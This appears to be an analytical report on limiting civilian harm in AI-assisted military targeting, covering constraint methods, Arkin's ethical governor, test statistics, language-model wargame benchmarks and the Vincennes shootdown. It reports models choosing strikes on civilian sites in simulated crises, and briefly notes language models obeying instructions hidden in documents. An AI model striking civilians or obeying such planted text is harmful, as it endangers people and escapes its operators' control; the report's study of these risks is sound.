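Suppose one strike is certain to kill two civilians in a house. Another, on a depot, will probably kill nobody but has a 5 percent chance of setting off munitions and killing 40. Both have an expected toll of two, so if each target is worth 8 and the penalty is 2 per expected death, both strikes score 4. A limit on average harm would also either allow both or rule out both.

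A chance constraint can. It limits the probability of a large loss:

$$P(D > 10) \le 0.01$$

The rule allows at most a 1 percent chance of killing more than ten civilians. The strike on the house passes because it never kills more than ten, but the strike on the depot fails because it has a 5 percent chance of doing so.

The same rule would permit a strike certain to kill ten people, or one with a 0.9 percent chance of killing 400, because it doesn't depend on how far a disaster exceeds the limit. Designers can account for this by limiting the average death toll in the worst 1 percent of outcomes, a measure that financial firms use for large losses. On that measure, the strike on the house scores 2, the depot 40, and the 0.9 percent chance of 400 deaths 360.

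A small risk per strike also becomes a large risk over many strikes. US forces reportedly struck about 340 targets a day in the Iran war. If each strike had the maximum allowed 1 percent chance of killing more than ten civilians, and the outcomes were independent, the chance that at least one did so on a given day would be about 97 percent.

Engineers use chance constraints to plan power grids and robot routes, where records or repeated trials help them estimate the probabilities. A collateral damage estimate usually gives one number for a strike rather than probabilities for a range of outcomes. The US method also leaves out secondary explosions, so its estimate for the depot strike would omit the 5 percent chance of disaster that the constraint is meant to limit.

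### Putting civilians first

Under a strict priority ordering, the policy first finds the actions with the lowest estimated civilian harm and then picks the one with the greatest military value. No military gain, however large, can justify an action with higher estimated civilian harm.

For an attacking force, this rule nearly always means holding fire, because almost any strike near people carries some risk. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a single death would rule out destroying a launcher aimed at a city. Designers can tell the software to treat all estimates below, say, 0.5 expected deaths as equal, but that turns the ordering into a threshold. The law doesn't impose a strict ordering, since it permits incidental harm that is not excessive.

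The ordering suits defence better, where a policy could minimise civilian deaths first and save interceptors second. But a policy that strictly followed the ordering would fire its last interceptor to reduce expected deaths by 0.001, leaving none for the next day's rockets.

Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the best-known strict ordering, rank not harming humans above obeying orders, and obeying orders above the robot's own survival. Nallur (2020), in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics*, describes an experiment in which Vanderelst and Winfield gave these laws to a small humanoid robot. Every few seconds, a module predicted the results of the robot's next action and blocked the action if it would break a law. The researchers encoded the ordering as negative scores, with the largest penalty for harming a human. Nallur warns that this made the robot's ethics extremely fragile,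 because a single typing error in the code could reverse its priorities.

### Blocking forbidden actions

An action mask removes forbidden options before the policy chooses:

$$a^{*} = \arg\max_{a \,\in\, A_{\text{allowed}}(s)} Q(s,a)$$

Q(s,a) is the policy's score for action a in state s, and the policy can pick only from the allowed set. A shield checks the action after the policy picks it and, if it isn't allowed, replaces it, usually with holding fire. A high score can't override either limit.

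Military researchers have already used masks. Palmas used one to speed up training, and Mouton and colleagues used one to protect missile crews.

According to Nallur, constraints of this kind make it mathematically certain that a forbidden state will never occur, provided that the software can satisfy them. They also make it possible to identify which rule stopped an action, which a penalty inside a learned policy does not. The survey's main objection is that a designer has to choose the rules in advance, so the software may have no rule for an unforeseen situation. An early attempt to write ethical rules in formal logic also had trouble with simple contradictions between them.

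A policy will also choose actions that only just satisfy a rule. If a shield forbids aiming within 100 metres of a clinic, and the best target is beside the clinic, the highest-scoring permitted aim point may be at 101 metres, which is little safer for the patients than 100.

Blocking an action works best when there is a safe alternative. An attacking system can hold fire, but if a shield blocks the interception of a rocket over a village because of falling debris, the rocket may hit a town. If one rule protects the village and another protects the town, the software can't satisfy both, and someone has to decide beforehand which rule takes priority.

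### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, designed the best-known shield for weapons, with funding from the US Army. His ethical governor sits between the software that proposes an attack and the hardware that carries it out. It permits an attack only if

$$(p \ge \tau)\;\wedge\;\neg(F_1 \vee F_2 \vee \dots)\;\wedge\;(O_1 \vee O_2 \vee \dots)$$

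The software's confidence p in the target's identity must reach a threshold τ set before the mission. None of the prohibitions F, which come from the laws of war and the mission's rules of engagement, may apply. At least one obligation O in the rules of engagement must also call for the attack, so the governor holds fire by default.

If an attack passes, the governor searches the available weapons and release points for the combination expected to cause the least harm. It then compares that harm with the target's importance, rated from 1 to 5. Level 1 allows no collateral damage, level 2 allows low damage, levels 3 and 4 allow medium damage, and level 5 allows high damage.

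Arkin's team demonstrated the governor on a simulated drone in 2009. In one scenario, the drone found enemy soldiers at a funeral in a cemetery, and the governor stopped the attack because a rule prohibited attacks on cultural sites. That rule protected the cemetery rather than the mourners, so it would not have applied to the same funeral in an open field.

In another scenario an enemy convoy stood between a hospital, a block of flats and a taxi. The governor rejected release points that would have damaged the hospital or the flats and found one that spared both. The attack might still have killed the people in the taxi, which the software counted as acceptable for a target at level 2.

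The demonstration used hypothetical numbers, and its design assumed that software would eventually distinguish combatants from civilians accurately. The attacking software proposed an attack on every enemy it identified, rather than using a learned policy. A governor can in principle check proposals from any source, including a learned policy, but the demonstration shows only that the rules worked when the software had the right facts.

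The five-level scale is the weakest part. Someone has to translate "excessive" into a table before the mission, and the table sets no upper limit on harm at level 5. Nallur writes that no known ethical governor could make the inference needed to judge whether a response is proportional. Musandu (2014), an independent researcher whose own alternative is an untested outline, objects that the governor can't learn and that its finite list of constraints could block many lawful attacks. Blocking too much is less dangerous for civilians near a target than blocking too little, but a force whose weapons were constantly blocked would have a reason to switch the governor off.

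It is unclear whether any armed force has adopted the governor. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that its use by the Pentagon was a question for the Pentagon, and that researchers get "little or no feedback" after handing in such projects.

### Learning proportionality from examples

If nobody can write down a satisfactory rule for proportionality, software might learn one from people's judgements. A common method shows people pairs of options and fits a score R to their choices:

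$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(R(a)-R(b))}}$$

The larger the gap between two options' scores, the more often people should prefer the higher-scoring option. Language model developers use this method to train models to give answers that people like. The resulting score can serve as a reward function, but it guarantees only some agreement with the people who made the judgements, on cases like those they saw.

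Researchers in machine ethics have tried having programs learn from medical cases. Nallur describes a program that derived general rules from training cases to advise nurses. If a patient refused an antibiotic, for example, it could advise the nurse to try again to change the patient's mind. Its designers never tested it with people at work.

When software learns targeting from human judgements, the quality of those judgements matters more than their number. One Israeli officer described targets being approved in 20 seconds. Software trained on such approvals would learn what hurried officers approve, and thousands more of them wouldn't teach it what a careful commander would decide.

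Maathuis's *Proportionality Assessment in Military Operations Based on SARSA and PPO Models* is the most direct recent attempt to compute proportionality. It trains a policy on a set of expert rules rather than on individual judgements. Each attack is described by four facts: injuries (low, medium or high), deaths (low, medium or high), whether objects are damaged, and military advantage on another three-step scale. That gives 3 × 3 × 2 × 3 = 54 cases. The policy labels each case "proportional" or "disproportional", and earns 10 points if the label matches the rules and loses 10 if it doesn't. A second version counts psychological harm among the injuries.

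Maathuis compared two training algorithms. PPO, which limits how far the policy can change in each update, matched the rules in every case in both versions. SARSA, which updates a table of scores after each step, matched them about 44 percent of the time in the basic version and 41 percent in the version with psychological harm. Since there are only two labels, random guessing would have matched about half. SARSA also labelled more than half of the disproportional attacks as proportional, which is the more dangerous kind of error.

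The perfect score is less impressive than it looks because the researcher needed the right label for every case to award the points. A printed table of 54 rows would also have scored 100 percent, without any training. Maathuis describes no test on cases kept out of training and acknowledges possible overfitting, which means learning the training cases without being able to handle new ones. The score measures agreement with the rules, and the study doesn't establish that military lawyers would agree with those rules.

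Describing each case with four facts on coarse scales also leaves out much of what matters legally. If "high" begins at 20 deaths, an attack expected to kill 200 gets the same rating as one expected to kill 20. The cases don't record how certain the estimate is, or whether waiting an hour would spare most of the people. And the reward treats stopping a lawful attack as no worse or better than approving an unlawful one.

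Some legal objections would remain even with better data. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a benchmark of language models in simulated military decisions, reads Article 57 of Additional Protocol I as requiring humans to plan and decide on an attack. *Law at the Speed of AI* sets out the position that accountability for using weapons "cannot be transferred to machines". On that view, a correct label from a machine doesn't discharge the commander's duty, because the commander has to make the judgement.

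These objections apply fully to software that decides, but less to software that advises, which is what Maathuis proposes. One advantage of explicit rules is that a lawyer can read a table of 54 cases and dispute a single row, which is impossible with a commander's unspoken sense of what is excessive. Still, using the table to flag attacks for closer review would be safer than using it to label them "proportional", because that label implies that the question the commander has to answer is already settled.

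*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* tests language models against thresholds for acceptable civilian harm, which it sets using the US non-combatant casualty value. The thresholds give testers something definite to count, but the count measures compliance with a threshold rather than proportionality.

### Asking a person when the software is unsure

Another approach is to let the software act or advise only when its confidence is high, and to leave everything else to a person. In the simplest version, the software accepts the label "military" if the score p is at least τ and "civilian" if p is at most 1 − τ, and refers anything in between to a person.

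If the scores are accurate, this rule guarantees that at most 5 percent of the labels the software accepts will be wrong when τ is 0.95. That could still mean 500 wrong labels out of 10,000. Scores are often less accurate on images unlike those in the training data, and war produces many such images.

*Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025), a white paper by the German sensor manufacturer HENSOLDT and the research institute Fraunhofer IOSB, describes a design for a submarine's surveillance display. A periscope camera picks up a fishing boat, and the classifier's scores for "military" and "civilian" are too close for a clear decision. The display warns the operator that the software needs help. It also shows heat maps of the parts of the image that contributed to each score, which reveal that the boat's harpoon wrongly raised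 the military score.

Deferral helps in this example because a person can recognise a harpoon on a fishing boat at a glance. But if the harpoon had raised the military score to 0.97, the software would have made the same mistake without deferring to anyone. The white paper illustrates a design with schematic screens and doesn't measure how often operators would get the answer right. HENSOLDT and Fraunhofer IOSB conclude that a human should remain the "final and sole decision-maker", which is a stricter rule than deferring only in doubtful cases.

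Deferring to a person also takes time, and an air-defense battery may get no answer when an incoming rocket is seconds from a town. The designer therefore has to decide beforehand what the system does if nobody replies.

### A house recorded as empty

If five people are sheltering in a house that the data list as empty, the methods fail in different ways but with the same result.

| Method | What happens if the software believes the house is empty | Where researchers have tried the method |
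|---|---|---|
| Penalty | It deducts nothing | Simulated air combat, for altitude and position |
| Constrained Markov decision process | The strike adds nothing to the total | Mostly simulated robots |
| Chance constraint | The calculated chance of a large loss is zero | Power grids and robot routes |
| Strict priority | The strike looks as harmless as holding fire | A humanoid robot, using weighted scores |
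| Mask or shield | It blocks nothing unless a rule covers the building | Simulated air defence, to protect missile crews |
| Ethical governor | It predicts no civilian casualties in the house | A simulated drone |
| Learned judgement | It rates the deaths as low | Medical cases and 54 military cases |
| Deferral | It asks nobody if its confidence is high | Concept displays |

Raising the penalty from 2 to 2,000 doesn't help, because it is multiplied by zero, and neither does lowering a cap from ten deaths to one.

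Errors in the estimates do damage even when they cancel out on average. Suppose a strike on any of five houses would kill five people on average, but the software estimates six deaths at four of the houses and one death at the fifth. The estimates average five, so comparing their average with the true average would not reveal the errors. With a target value of 8 and a penalty of 2 per estimated death, the first four houses score −4 and the policy does not strike them. The fifth house scores 6, so the policy strikes it and kills five people on average.

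A policy that searches for high scores will favour targets where someone has underestimated the civilian harm, an effect decision analysts call the optimizer's curse. Overestimates don't compensate, because they only prevent strikes that the policy should have refused anyway. The effect gets worse as software supplies more candidate targets, since a longer list contains more large underestimates.

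Training in simulation is a partial remedy. The simulator records where every simulated civilian is, so the reward can count people the policy can't see. Suppose that one in four simulated houses that look empty holds five people, and that a strike would kill all five. A strike on such a house then kills 1.25 people on average and scores 5.5, so the policy learns to strike. If displaced families have filled four in five of those houses in a real war, the expected toll is four deaths and the correct score is 0. The policy will still strike, because it was trained on the designers' wrong guess about the proportion.

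A more cautious remedy is to assume that people are present when information is missing. If nobody has checked a house recently, the software can assign it five expected deaths instead of zero, which makes the score −2 and stops the strike until someone checks. The US method of 2015 does something similar for tents with unknown occupants. The assumption will delay or prevent some lawful strikes on empty buildings, and commanders under pressure may want a lower default. It also works only for mapped buildings.

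## How can anyone verify that a system will respect those limits?

Nobody can verify a claim as broad as "this system protects civilians", because no set of tests covers every place, enemy and season in which a force might use it. Testers can sometimes verify narrower claims, such as that a classifier labels fewer than one in 1,000 civilian vehicles as military in daylight video from a particular drone camera.

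*Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) divides the case for trusting a system into a claim, the evidence for it, and an argument that evidence from the tests applies to the system in use. After reviewing 240 documented testing practices, the paper concludes that the argument is the weakest of the three for agentic AI, meaning software that works through many steps and chooses its own sources and tools. Simpler systems need the same argument. If testers filmed their civilian vehicles on a desert range, someone has to explain why the result should hold in a city full of minibuses, however many flights were made over the range.

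### Data audits

A data audit compares the records a system uses with the world they describe. It can support a claim such as "this map includes at least 99 percent of the inhabited buildings in the district", but not a claim about what the software will do with the map.

To find villages missing from the map, the auditors have to pick inhabited places in the district at random on the ground and look each one up. If they only check the map's 5,000 entries, they may find houses plotted in the wrong street, but they won't find a village that has no entry. A national average can also hide a regional gap. If 1 percent of a country's inhabited buildings are missing from the map and nearly all of the missing buildings are in one desert region, the map includes 99 percent of them nationally but leaves out much of that region.

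Auditors can check training data in a similar way. Counting the harmless buildings in the Gospel's data would have exposed its reported shortage of non-targets. Auditors can also ask a second group of people to label a sample of images without seeing the original labels. If the two groups disagree about one vehicle in ten, a classifier that matches the first group 99 percent of the time has partly learned that group's labeling habits.

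### Simulation and live trials

In simulation, testers can run a policy through millions of raids, including some that would be too dangerous to stage, and they know where every simulated civilian was. But the results may not hold outside the simulator. Palmas's interception policy, for instance, has only been run against simulated drones that don't react to the defence.

Simulation is better for finding faults than for ruling them out. If a policy strikes a crowded shelter in simulation, it probably has a fault worth fixing. But a policy that never does so could still strike one in the next war, because the simulation may not have included the kind of shelter people will use then.

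Live trials use real sensors, weather and radio links, so they can reveal faults that the simulator's designers didn't think of. But they are expensive, and testers can't endanger real civilians to check whether the system withholds fire, so they must use empty buildings and dummies.

Some live trials don't need a weapon. A drone can film ordinary traffic while the classifier labels it, and people can check the labels afterwards. This allows thousands of trials at low cost, but they test only recognition, and peacetime traffic may look quite different from wartime traffic.

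### How many clean trials rule out a rare failure?

Suppose a system fails with probability p in each trial, and the trials are independent. The probability of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 percent gives the 95 percent upper bound, the highest failure rate that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

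After 100 trials without a failure, a system's failure rate could still be as high as 3 percent. Showing with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, because a system with a higher rate would pass them all less than 5 percent of the time. Both limits are 3 divided by the number of trials, and the 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

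Any failure makes the test longer.

| Failures observed | Trials needed to show a rate below one in 1,000 |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 3,000 |
| 1 | About 4,700 |
| 2 | About 6,300 |

If each trial used a David's Sling interceptor, at about 1 million shekels each, 3,000 trials would cost about 3 billion shekels. And a failure rate of one in 1,000 isn't a very demanding standard. Over the 13,000 targets that US forces reportedly struck in 38 days in Iran, it would allow about 13 failures.

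The trials also have to be independent. Suppose testers film 30 villages and run the classifier on 100 clips from each, for a total of 3,000 trials. If the classifier's mistakes depend on what the roofs look like, its results on clips from the same village will tend to be right or wrong together. The 3,000 trials then provide little more evidence than 30 independent ones, and the upper bound is about 10 percent instead of 0.1 percent.

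Richard and colleagues doubt that repeated runs of agentic software are independent, because each step depends on the one before and an early variation can change the whole run. Software with a memory may also carry something over from one run to the next. They inferred these problems mainly from how such systems work and did no experiments of their own.

The bound fails when conditions in war differ from those in the tests. Suppose all 3,000 failure-free trials took place in open country, but a fifth of real strikes are in a city where the system fails one time in 50. The overall failure rate is then at least 0.2 × 0.02, or 0.4 percent, which is four times the bound, and the test results would not show it.

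### When nearly everything in view is civilian

A classifier can be right 95 percent of the time and still be wrong about most of the objects it flags as targets. Suppose a drone films 10,000 objects, of which 100 are lawful targets, and the classifier is right 95 percent of the time on both the targets and the other objects. It will flag 95 lawful targets and 495 objects that are not lawful targets.

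| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lawful targets | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Everything else | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

The classifier flags 590 objects, of which 95, or 16 percent, are lawful targets. False alarms outnumber correct flags because there are 99 times as many objects that are not lawful targets as objects that are.

A laboratory test can easily hide this. If testers use 100 images of lawful targets and 100 of civilian objects, the same classifier flags 95 of the targets and 5 of the civilian objects, so 95 percent of its flags are right. That percentage is high because half the objects in the test are targets. Testers therefore need to report the false-alarm rate separately, and someone has to estimate how many civilian objects the system will encounter in use.

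In the example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 5 percent to just under 1 percent for half the flags to be right, and to about one in 2,000 for 95 percent to be right. By the rule above, showing a rate that low takes about 6,000 trials on civilian objects alone without a false alarm.

A second check helps if its errors are independent of the first check's errors. If an independent source, also right 95 percent of the time, reviews the 590 flagged objects, it will keep about 90 of the lawful targets and 25 of the others, so about 78 percent of the objects still flagged will be lawful targets. Two classifiers given the same blurred image will probably make many of the same mistakes, so the improvement will be smaller. An informant who knows the truck's owner might add more, if he didn't also supply the tip that sent the drone there.

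### Proofs of narrow properties

A mathematical proof can show that something never happens, which no number of trials can do. In model checking, engineers describe a system as a set of possible states and the events that move it between them. A program then examines every state the system could reach.

If a weapon's release logic depends on five yes-or-no facts, including whether the operator has given a "go" and whether the radio link is working, it has at most 32 states. A program can quickly go through every state and confirm that the weapon never releases without a current "go". Testers would still have to check that the real code and hardware match this logic.

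Nallur describes a 2016 study that used model checking to verify that any plan chosen by an autonomous aircraft's planning software would violate no ethical rules or, if that was impossible, as few as possible. But the method assumed that the aircraft operated in a single context, which its designers had foreseen, and that only one plan could apply. Nallur considers it unsuitable for changing environments, where several plans might apply.

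Nobody can prove that software will never mistake a school for a barracks, because nobody can write down exactly which patterns of pixels are schools. Researchers can prove narrower claims about a neural network, such as that no change in brightness below a certain size will alter its label for a given image, but that label may still be wrong.

A proof also assumes that the system's data are accurate, so a shield that engineers had proved correct could still allow a strike on the occupied house recorded as empty.

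### Language models in simulated wars

Language models are harder to test than classifiers because a planning problem rarely has a single right answer. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Toby Drinkall of the Oxford Internet Institute makes testing manageable by limiting the models to a list of 30 actions. Drinkall ran 90 simulated crises, 30 each with GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 and LLaMA 3.1. In each crisis, copies of one model played six countries for 14 turns, and every country could choose three actions per turn.

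Half of the actions were strikes, with five on military targets, five on dual-use targets such as bridges and power stations, and five on civilian places such as hospitals and refugee camps. A strike on a civilian place counted as a breach of distinction. Drinkall also gave each dual-use and civilian target a fixed casualty value, averaged from three historical attacks. The value was 5 for a bridge, 30 for a railway station and 210 for a hospital.

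| Model | Simulations with a civilian strike | Civilian strikes per simulation | Dual-use strikes per simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 3.1 | 66.7% | 3.47 | 17.43 |
| GPT-4o | About a third | 1.50 | 16.83 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 16.7% | 0.90 | 14.77 |

The average casualty value of the dual-use and civilian strikes rose from 16.5 in the first four turns to 27.7 in the last five. Each target's value was fixed, so the models must have shifted towards targets with higher casualty values as the crisis went on. A test with only one decision per model would not have shown this.

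The breach rates are less informative than the ranking. Six countries with three actions a turn make up to 252 choices in a simulation, so Gemini's average of 0.90 civilian strikes is about one in 280 choices. A longer simulation would give the model more chances to strike civilians, so the breach rate would probably be higher. The sample is also small. Gemini's 16.7 percent is five simulations out of 30, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 6 to 35 percent. The evidence that LLaMA breached more often than the other two is fairly strong, but the gap between GPT-4o and Gemini could be due to chance.

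Drinkall acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged the models to be aggressive, and that the study needed more tests with differently worded prompts. The simulation left out random events and uncertain information. Its casualty values didn't depend on the time of day or on warnings, so the models couldn't reduce the harm from hitting a railway station by waiting until it was empty. Strikes on dual-use targets aren't necessarily unlawful, since a port can be a military objective.

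The study has no human players for comparison, so it doesn't show whether officers given the same menu would have done better. Newer models have since replaced all three. The results mainly show that such a test is possible, and they are a reason not to assume that one language model can safely be substituted for another.

### Tests of newer models

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. It gave each model 136 scenarios based on wars since 1945, with the names of countries and places removed, and asked for a course of action. Three military law experts wrote checklists for judging the answers. The main legal measure was how often a model recommended a lawful action in situations that called for legal restraint.

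Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest with 92.0 percent, followed by GPT-5.4 Pro with 88.5 percent and Gemini 3.1 Pro with 85.0 percent. Three large open models scored between 75.6 and 82.2 percent, while three models small enough to run on a laptop scored between 31.0 and 38.5 percent. Disproportionate force accounted for 38 percent of all violations, and attacks on protected sites for 27 percent.

Models that named the relevant legal constraint more often also complied more often. Li and colleagues conclude that most violations happened because the model failed to identify the constraint. If so, telling a model more firmly to obey the law would do little good when it hasn't identified a building as a hospital.

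One reason to be cautious about these scores is that the two highest-scoring models each helped to judge their own answers. The judges were GPT-5.4 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and DeepSeek-V3.2, which applied the checklists and decided by majority vote. Li and colleagues argue that the experts' checklists leave the judges little discretion, but Richard and colleagues cite research in which AI judges changed their verdicts when the same instructions were worded differently.

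The preprint also dates the tests to January and February 2026, but the research group Epoch AI dates GPT-5.4 Pro to 5 March. With only 136 scenarios, the 3.5-point gap between first and second place could easily be due to chance, at least if each scenario gave a model about one occasion to comply.

A model might also have recognised a famous war and repeated people's judgement of it. Li and colleagues removed scenarios that models seemed to have memorised, but their statistical test for this worked only on the open models. The three closed models refused the scenarios linked to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, although the violence was similar. This suggests that removing the names didn't fully disguise the conflicts, and it is a reason not to treat refusals as a sign of legal judgement.

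*ARMOR 2025* (2026) tests models with multiple-choice questions about military rules. In one sample question, a strike is likely to cause 15 civilian casualties for a "significant" military advantage, and the model must choose the main constraint on it. The correct answer restates the rules on proportionality and precautions. A model can choose that answer without deciding whether 15 casualties would be excessive, so a good score shows recall of the rule but not the ability to apply it.

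### The US Air Force's 2025 experiments

In 2025 the US Air Force held three experiments, called DASH, to test whether software could help officers direct air battles. The second covered choosing a weapon for a target that someone had already identified. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025), Major General Robert Claude said that people produced three options in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, but that not all of the software's options would have worked.

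The mistakes were subtle. In The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, the general gave the example of the AI proposing a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather. He said such errors arose partly because the developers had only two weeks.

In *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy*, the service's own account, Henley calls the software's accuracy "on par with human performance" but gives no overall error rate. In one case, 70 percent of recommendations were valid, and a single change to the algorithm would have raised this above 90 percent. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour. At 70 percent validity, 1,800 of 6,000 solutions would be invalid, and checking all 6,000 at one minute each would take a person 100 hours.

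In the third experiment, people and tools made whole plans, covering matters such as how a bomber should approach and what support it would need. Henley writes in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that 97 percent of the best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48 percent of the plans people made. Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted this result with the subtle errors in other recent Air Force tests.

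The figures are encouraging for the software, especially since more than half of the human plans failed. But the 97 percent figure is for the best tool, and Henley doesn't report how many plans that tool made. If it made 100, the true rate could be from about 91 to 99 percent. The simulation also couldn't fully include weather, the source of the general's example, so staff announced airfield closures and delays themselves.

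None of the published figures measures civilian harm. A plan can be tactically valid and still put a bomb next to a crowded clinic, so these error rates can't support any claim about limits on civilian casualties.

### Deception and changes in behaviour

Random testing estimates how often a failure happens by chance, but an opponent can cause it on purpose. Suppose a classifier mislabels one image in 10,000. A tester might run thousands of images without seeing a mistake, while an opponent who discovers what triggers the mistake can cause it repeatedly. The 3/n rule does not apply when an opponent chooses the trials.

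Deception can endanger civilians as well as the force it is meant to fool. If fighters start moving weapons in bakery vans, a classifier trained on military trucks will miss the vans. After engineers retrain it to detect them, it may also flag vans driven by bakers.

Agentic software can also be deceived through text. Richard and colleagues cite experiments in which language models treated instructions hidden in documents as commands. A format check wouldn't catch this, because the document can be well formed. Testers can hire people to try to fool the system, and each success reveals a weakness. Failed attempts show only that those people couldn't fool it in the time they had.

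Civilians also change their behaviour during a war, without meaning to deceive anyone. Suppose that on a normal night 50 military vehicles and 5 civilian ones drive without headlights in a district. If a classifier flags every unlit vehicle as military, about 91 percent of its flags are correct. After a month of air strikes, 500 civilian drivers have switched off their lights for fear of being seen. With the same code, the classifier's flags are now correct about 9 percent of the time.

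### Updates after approval

A test result applies only to the version tested. Even a change meant only to make software run on smaller hardware can affect how well it follows legal limits. Li and colleagues compressed their three small models by storing each internal number in 4 bits instead of 16.

| Model | Legal compliance at 16 bits | Legal compliance at 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 38.5% | 14.5% |
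| Phi-3 Mini | 35.0% | 12.0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 31.0% | 7.5% |

These models were far too unreliable for targeting even before compression, and a larger model might lose less when compressed. But the result is a good reason to test the compressed version that troops will use rather than the original.

Repeating the full test after every update would be slow, so engineers usually rerun a fixed set of old cases. This can show that known faults haven't returned, but it can't reveal a new kind of fault. Developers who see the same cases repeatedly may also end up fitting the software to them, so testers should keep some cases secret.

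Testing many versions makes it more likely that one will pass by luck. A system that fails on average once in 1,000 trials has a 5 percent chance of getting through 3,000 trials without a failure. If a developer submits 14 versions that are all equally unreliable, and each faces 3,000 new trials, there is about a 51 percent chance that at least one passes.

Software that retains information can change without an update. Richard and colleagues imagine a system that keeps a picture of activity at sea and passes it from one watch officer to the next. The picture mixes observations with the system's own inferences without marking which is which. The version number stays the same, so nobody orders a new test, even though the system now relies on inferences it hadn't made when testers approved it.

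### Monitoring and review

Monitoring during use can show whether a system is still working under conditions like those in its tests. If a classifier normally flags 6 percent of vehicles and the share rises to 12 percent in a week, either the enemy has brought in more vehicles or the classifier has started making more mistakes. To find out which, someone has to check a random sample of vehicles, including some the classifier didn't flag, because otherwise its misses will go unnoticed.

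Rare failures are hard to monitor even when people notice every one. At 340 strikes a day, a failure rate of one in 1,000 produces about 2.4 failures a week, and twice that rate produces 4.8. But even at the lower rate, about 9 percent of weeks would have five or more failures. A commander who saw five might reasonably wait another week to be sure, while the strikes continued.

According to Richard and colleagues, current methods are better at detecting changes in a system's input data than changes in the behaviour of agentic software. A system may reorder its priorities in the same way whether it has misinterpreted the commander's intent or received new intelligence.

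Review after a strike can establish what happened and whether the casualty estimate was close. To estimate the failure rate, reviewers have to choose strikes at random. If they investigate only when someone complains, and half of the failures never lead to a complaint, a true rate of one in 500 will look like one in 1,000. If they fully investigated 300 randomly chosen strikes and found no unexpected civilian deaths, the upper bound on the rate of strikes causing such deaths would be about 1 percent. These investigations require access to the sites and witnesses. Reviewers also need a record of what the software proposed to tell whether a mistake came from the software or from the people using it.

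### What US and British guidance asks for

Richard and colleagues find that official test strategies, policy directives and programme announcements now promise rigorous testing during development and use, human judgement over important decisions, and evaluation that continues after the force accepts the system. The Pentagon's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons also requires realistic tests against opponents who adapt.

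Britain's Ministry of Defence published a strategy called *Future Advantage Through Evaluation* in January 2026. Richard and colleagues draw on it to define testing and evaluation as the disciplined collection and analysis of evidence to understand and improve systems and to assure that they are safe and fit for purpose. In June the Pentagon announced Agent Network, which will use AI agents to scan intelligence continuously and present commanders with options. The Pentagon promised "rigorous testing, operational evaluation and oversight".

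That promise describes activities but sets no pass mark. A programme could carry out all of them and still not specify how many civilian vehicles its software may flag, where, and with what confidence. Classified test plans may contain such figures, and Richard and colleagues acknowledge that their review of public documents would not have found them.

One proposal is to approve narrow claims about a system, and to set an expiry condition and assign a responsible owner for whatever remains uncertain. For example, a force could approve a classifier for daylight video of rural roads for 90 days. The approval would lapse early if the fighting moved into a city or if engineers changed the model, and a named officer would have to see new test results before renewing it.

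## Do human supervisors catch a system's mistakes?

Human supervisors do catch some mistakes, but nobody has published a reliable figure for how often they do so in war. Inquiries investigate the mistakes that got through, whereas often nobody writes a report when a crew recognises a false alarm and holds fire. The accident record therefore probably makes supervision look worse than it is. It is more useful for showing how supervision fails. One way is automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough independent checking. In the deadliest case here, though, the crew misread correct data from the machine.

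### Iran Air Flight 655, 1988

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The airliner had taken off for Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that Iran's air force also used, and its route took it towards the ship.

The ship's combat system, Aegis, tracked the airliner correctly. Investigators recovered the data tapes, and the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) describes an aircraft climbing steadily inside a civilian air corridor and sending the identification code its control tower had assigned. People, rather than Aegis, had to decide what type of aircraft it was.

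The crew believed the aircraft was an F-14 fighter diving at them. Early in the flight, one console briefly picked up a code that Iranian F-14s used. The code may have come from a military aircraft on the ground, because the operator had aimed the query at the airport and it didn't follow a target unless he moved it by hand. Later, a sailor repeatedly reported that the aircraft was losing height, though his own console would have shown it climbing. The console of the officer who advised the captain on air threats would have shown the same, but that officer passed the report on without checking. The large screens that the captain relied on couldn't show altitude in real time.

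The ship detected the airliner seven minutes and five seconds before the captain, William Rogers, decided to fire. He knew of a possible threat for about four of those minutes and had less than one minute to make the final decision. He had already chosen once to hold fire, when the aircraft was 20 miles away, because the ship had picked up no radar signals from it. One officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight, but nobody else in the control room challenged its identification as an F-14.

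Medical experts who advised the investigation suggested "scenario fulfilment" as an explanation, in which people who expect an attack misperceive information that doesn't fit. The military leadership mainly blamed Iran, for starting the gunfight and letting an airliner fly into it. The Los Angeles Times' *Iran Airbus Crash Tied to U.S. Errors* reports that nobody in the Navy faced discipline, and that the Pentagon planned to change the displays and give Aegis operators psychological tests.

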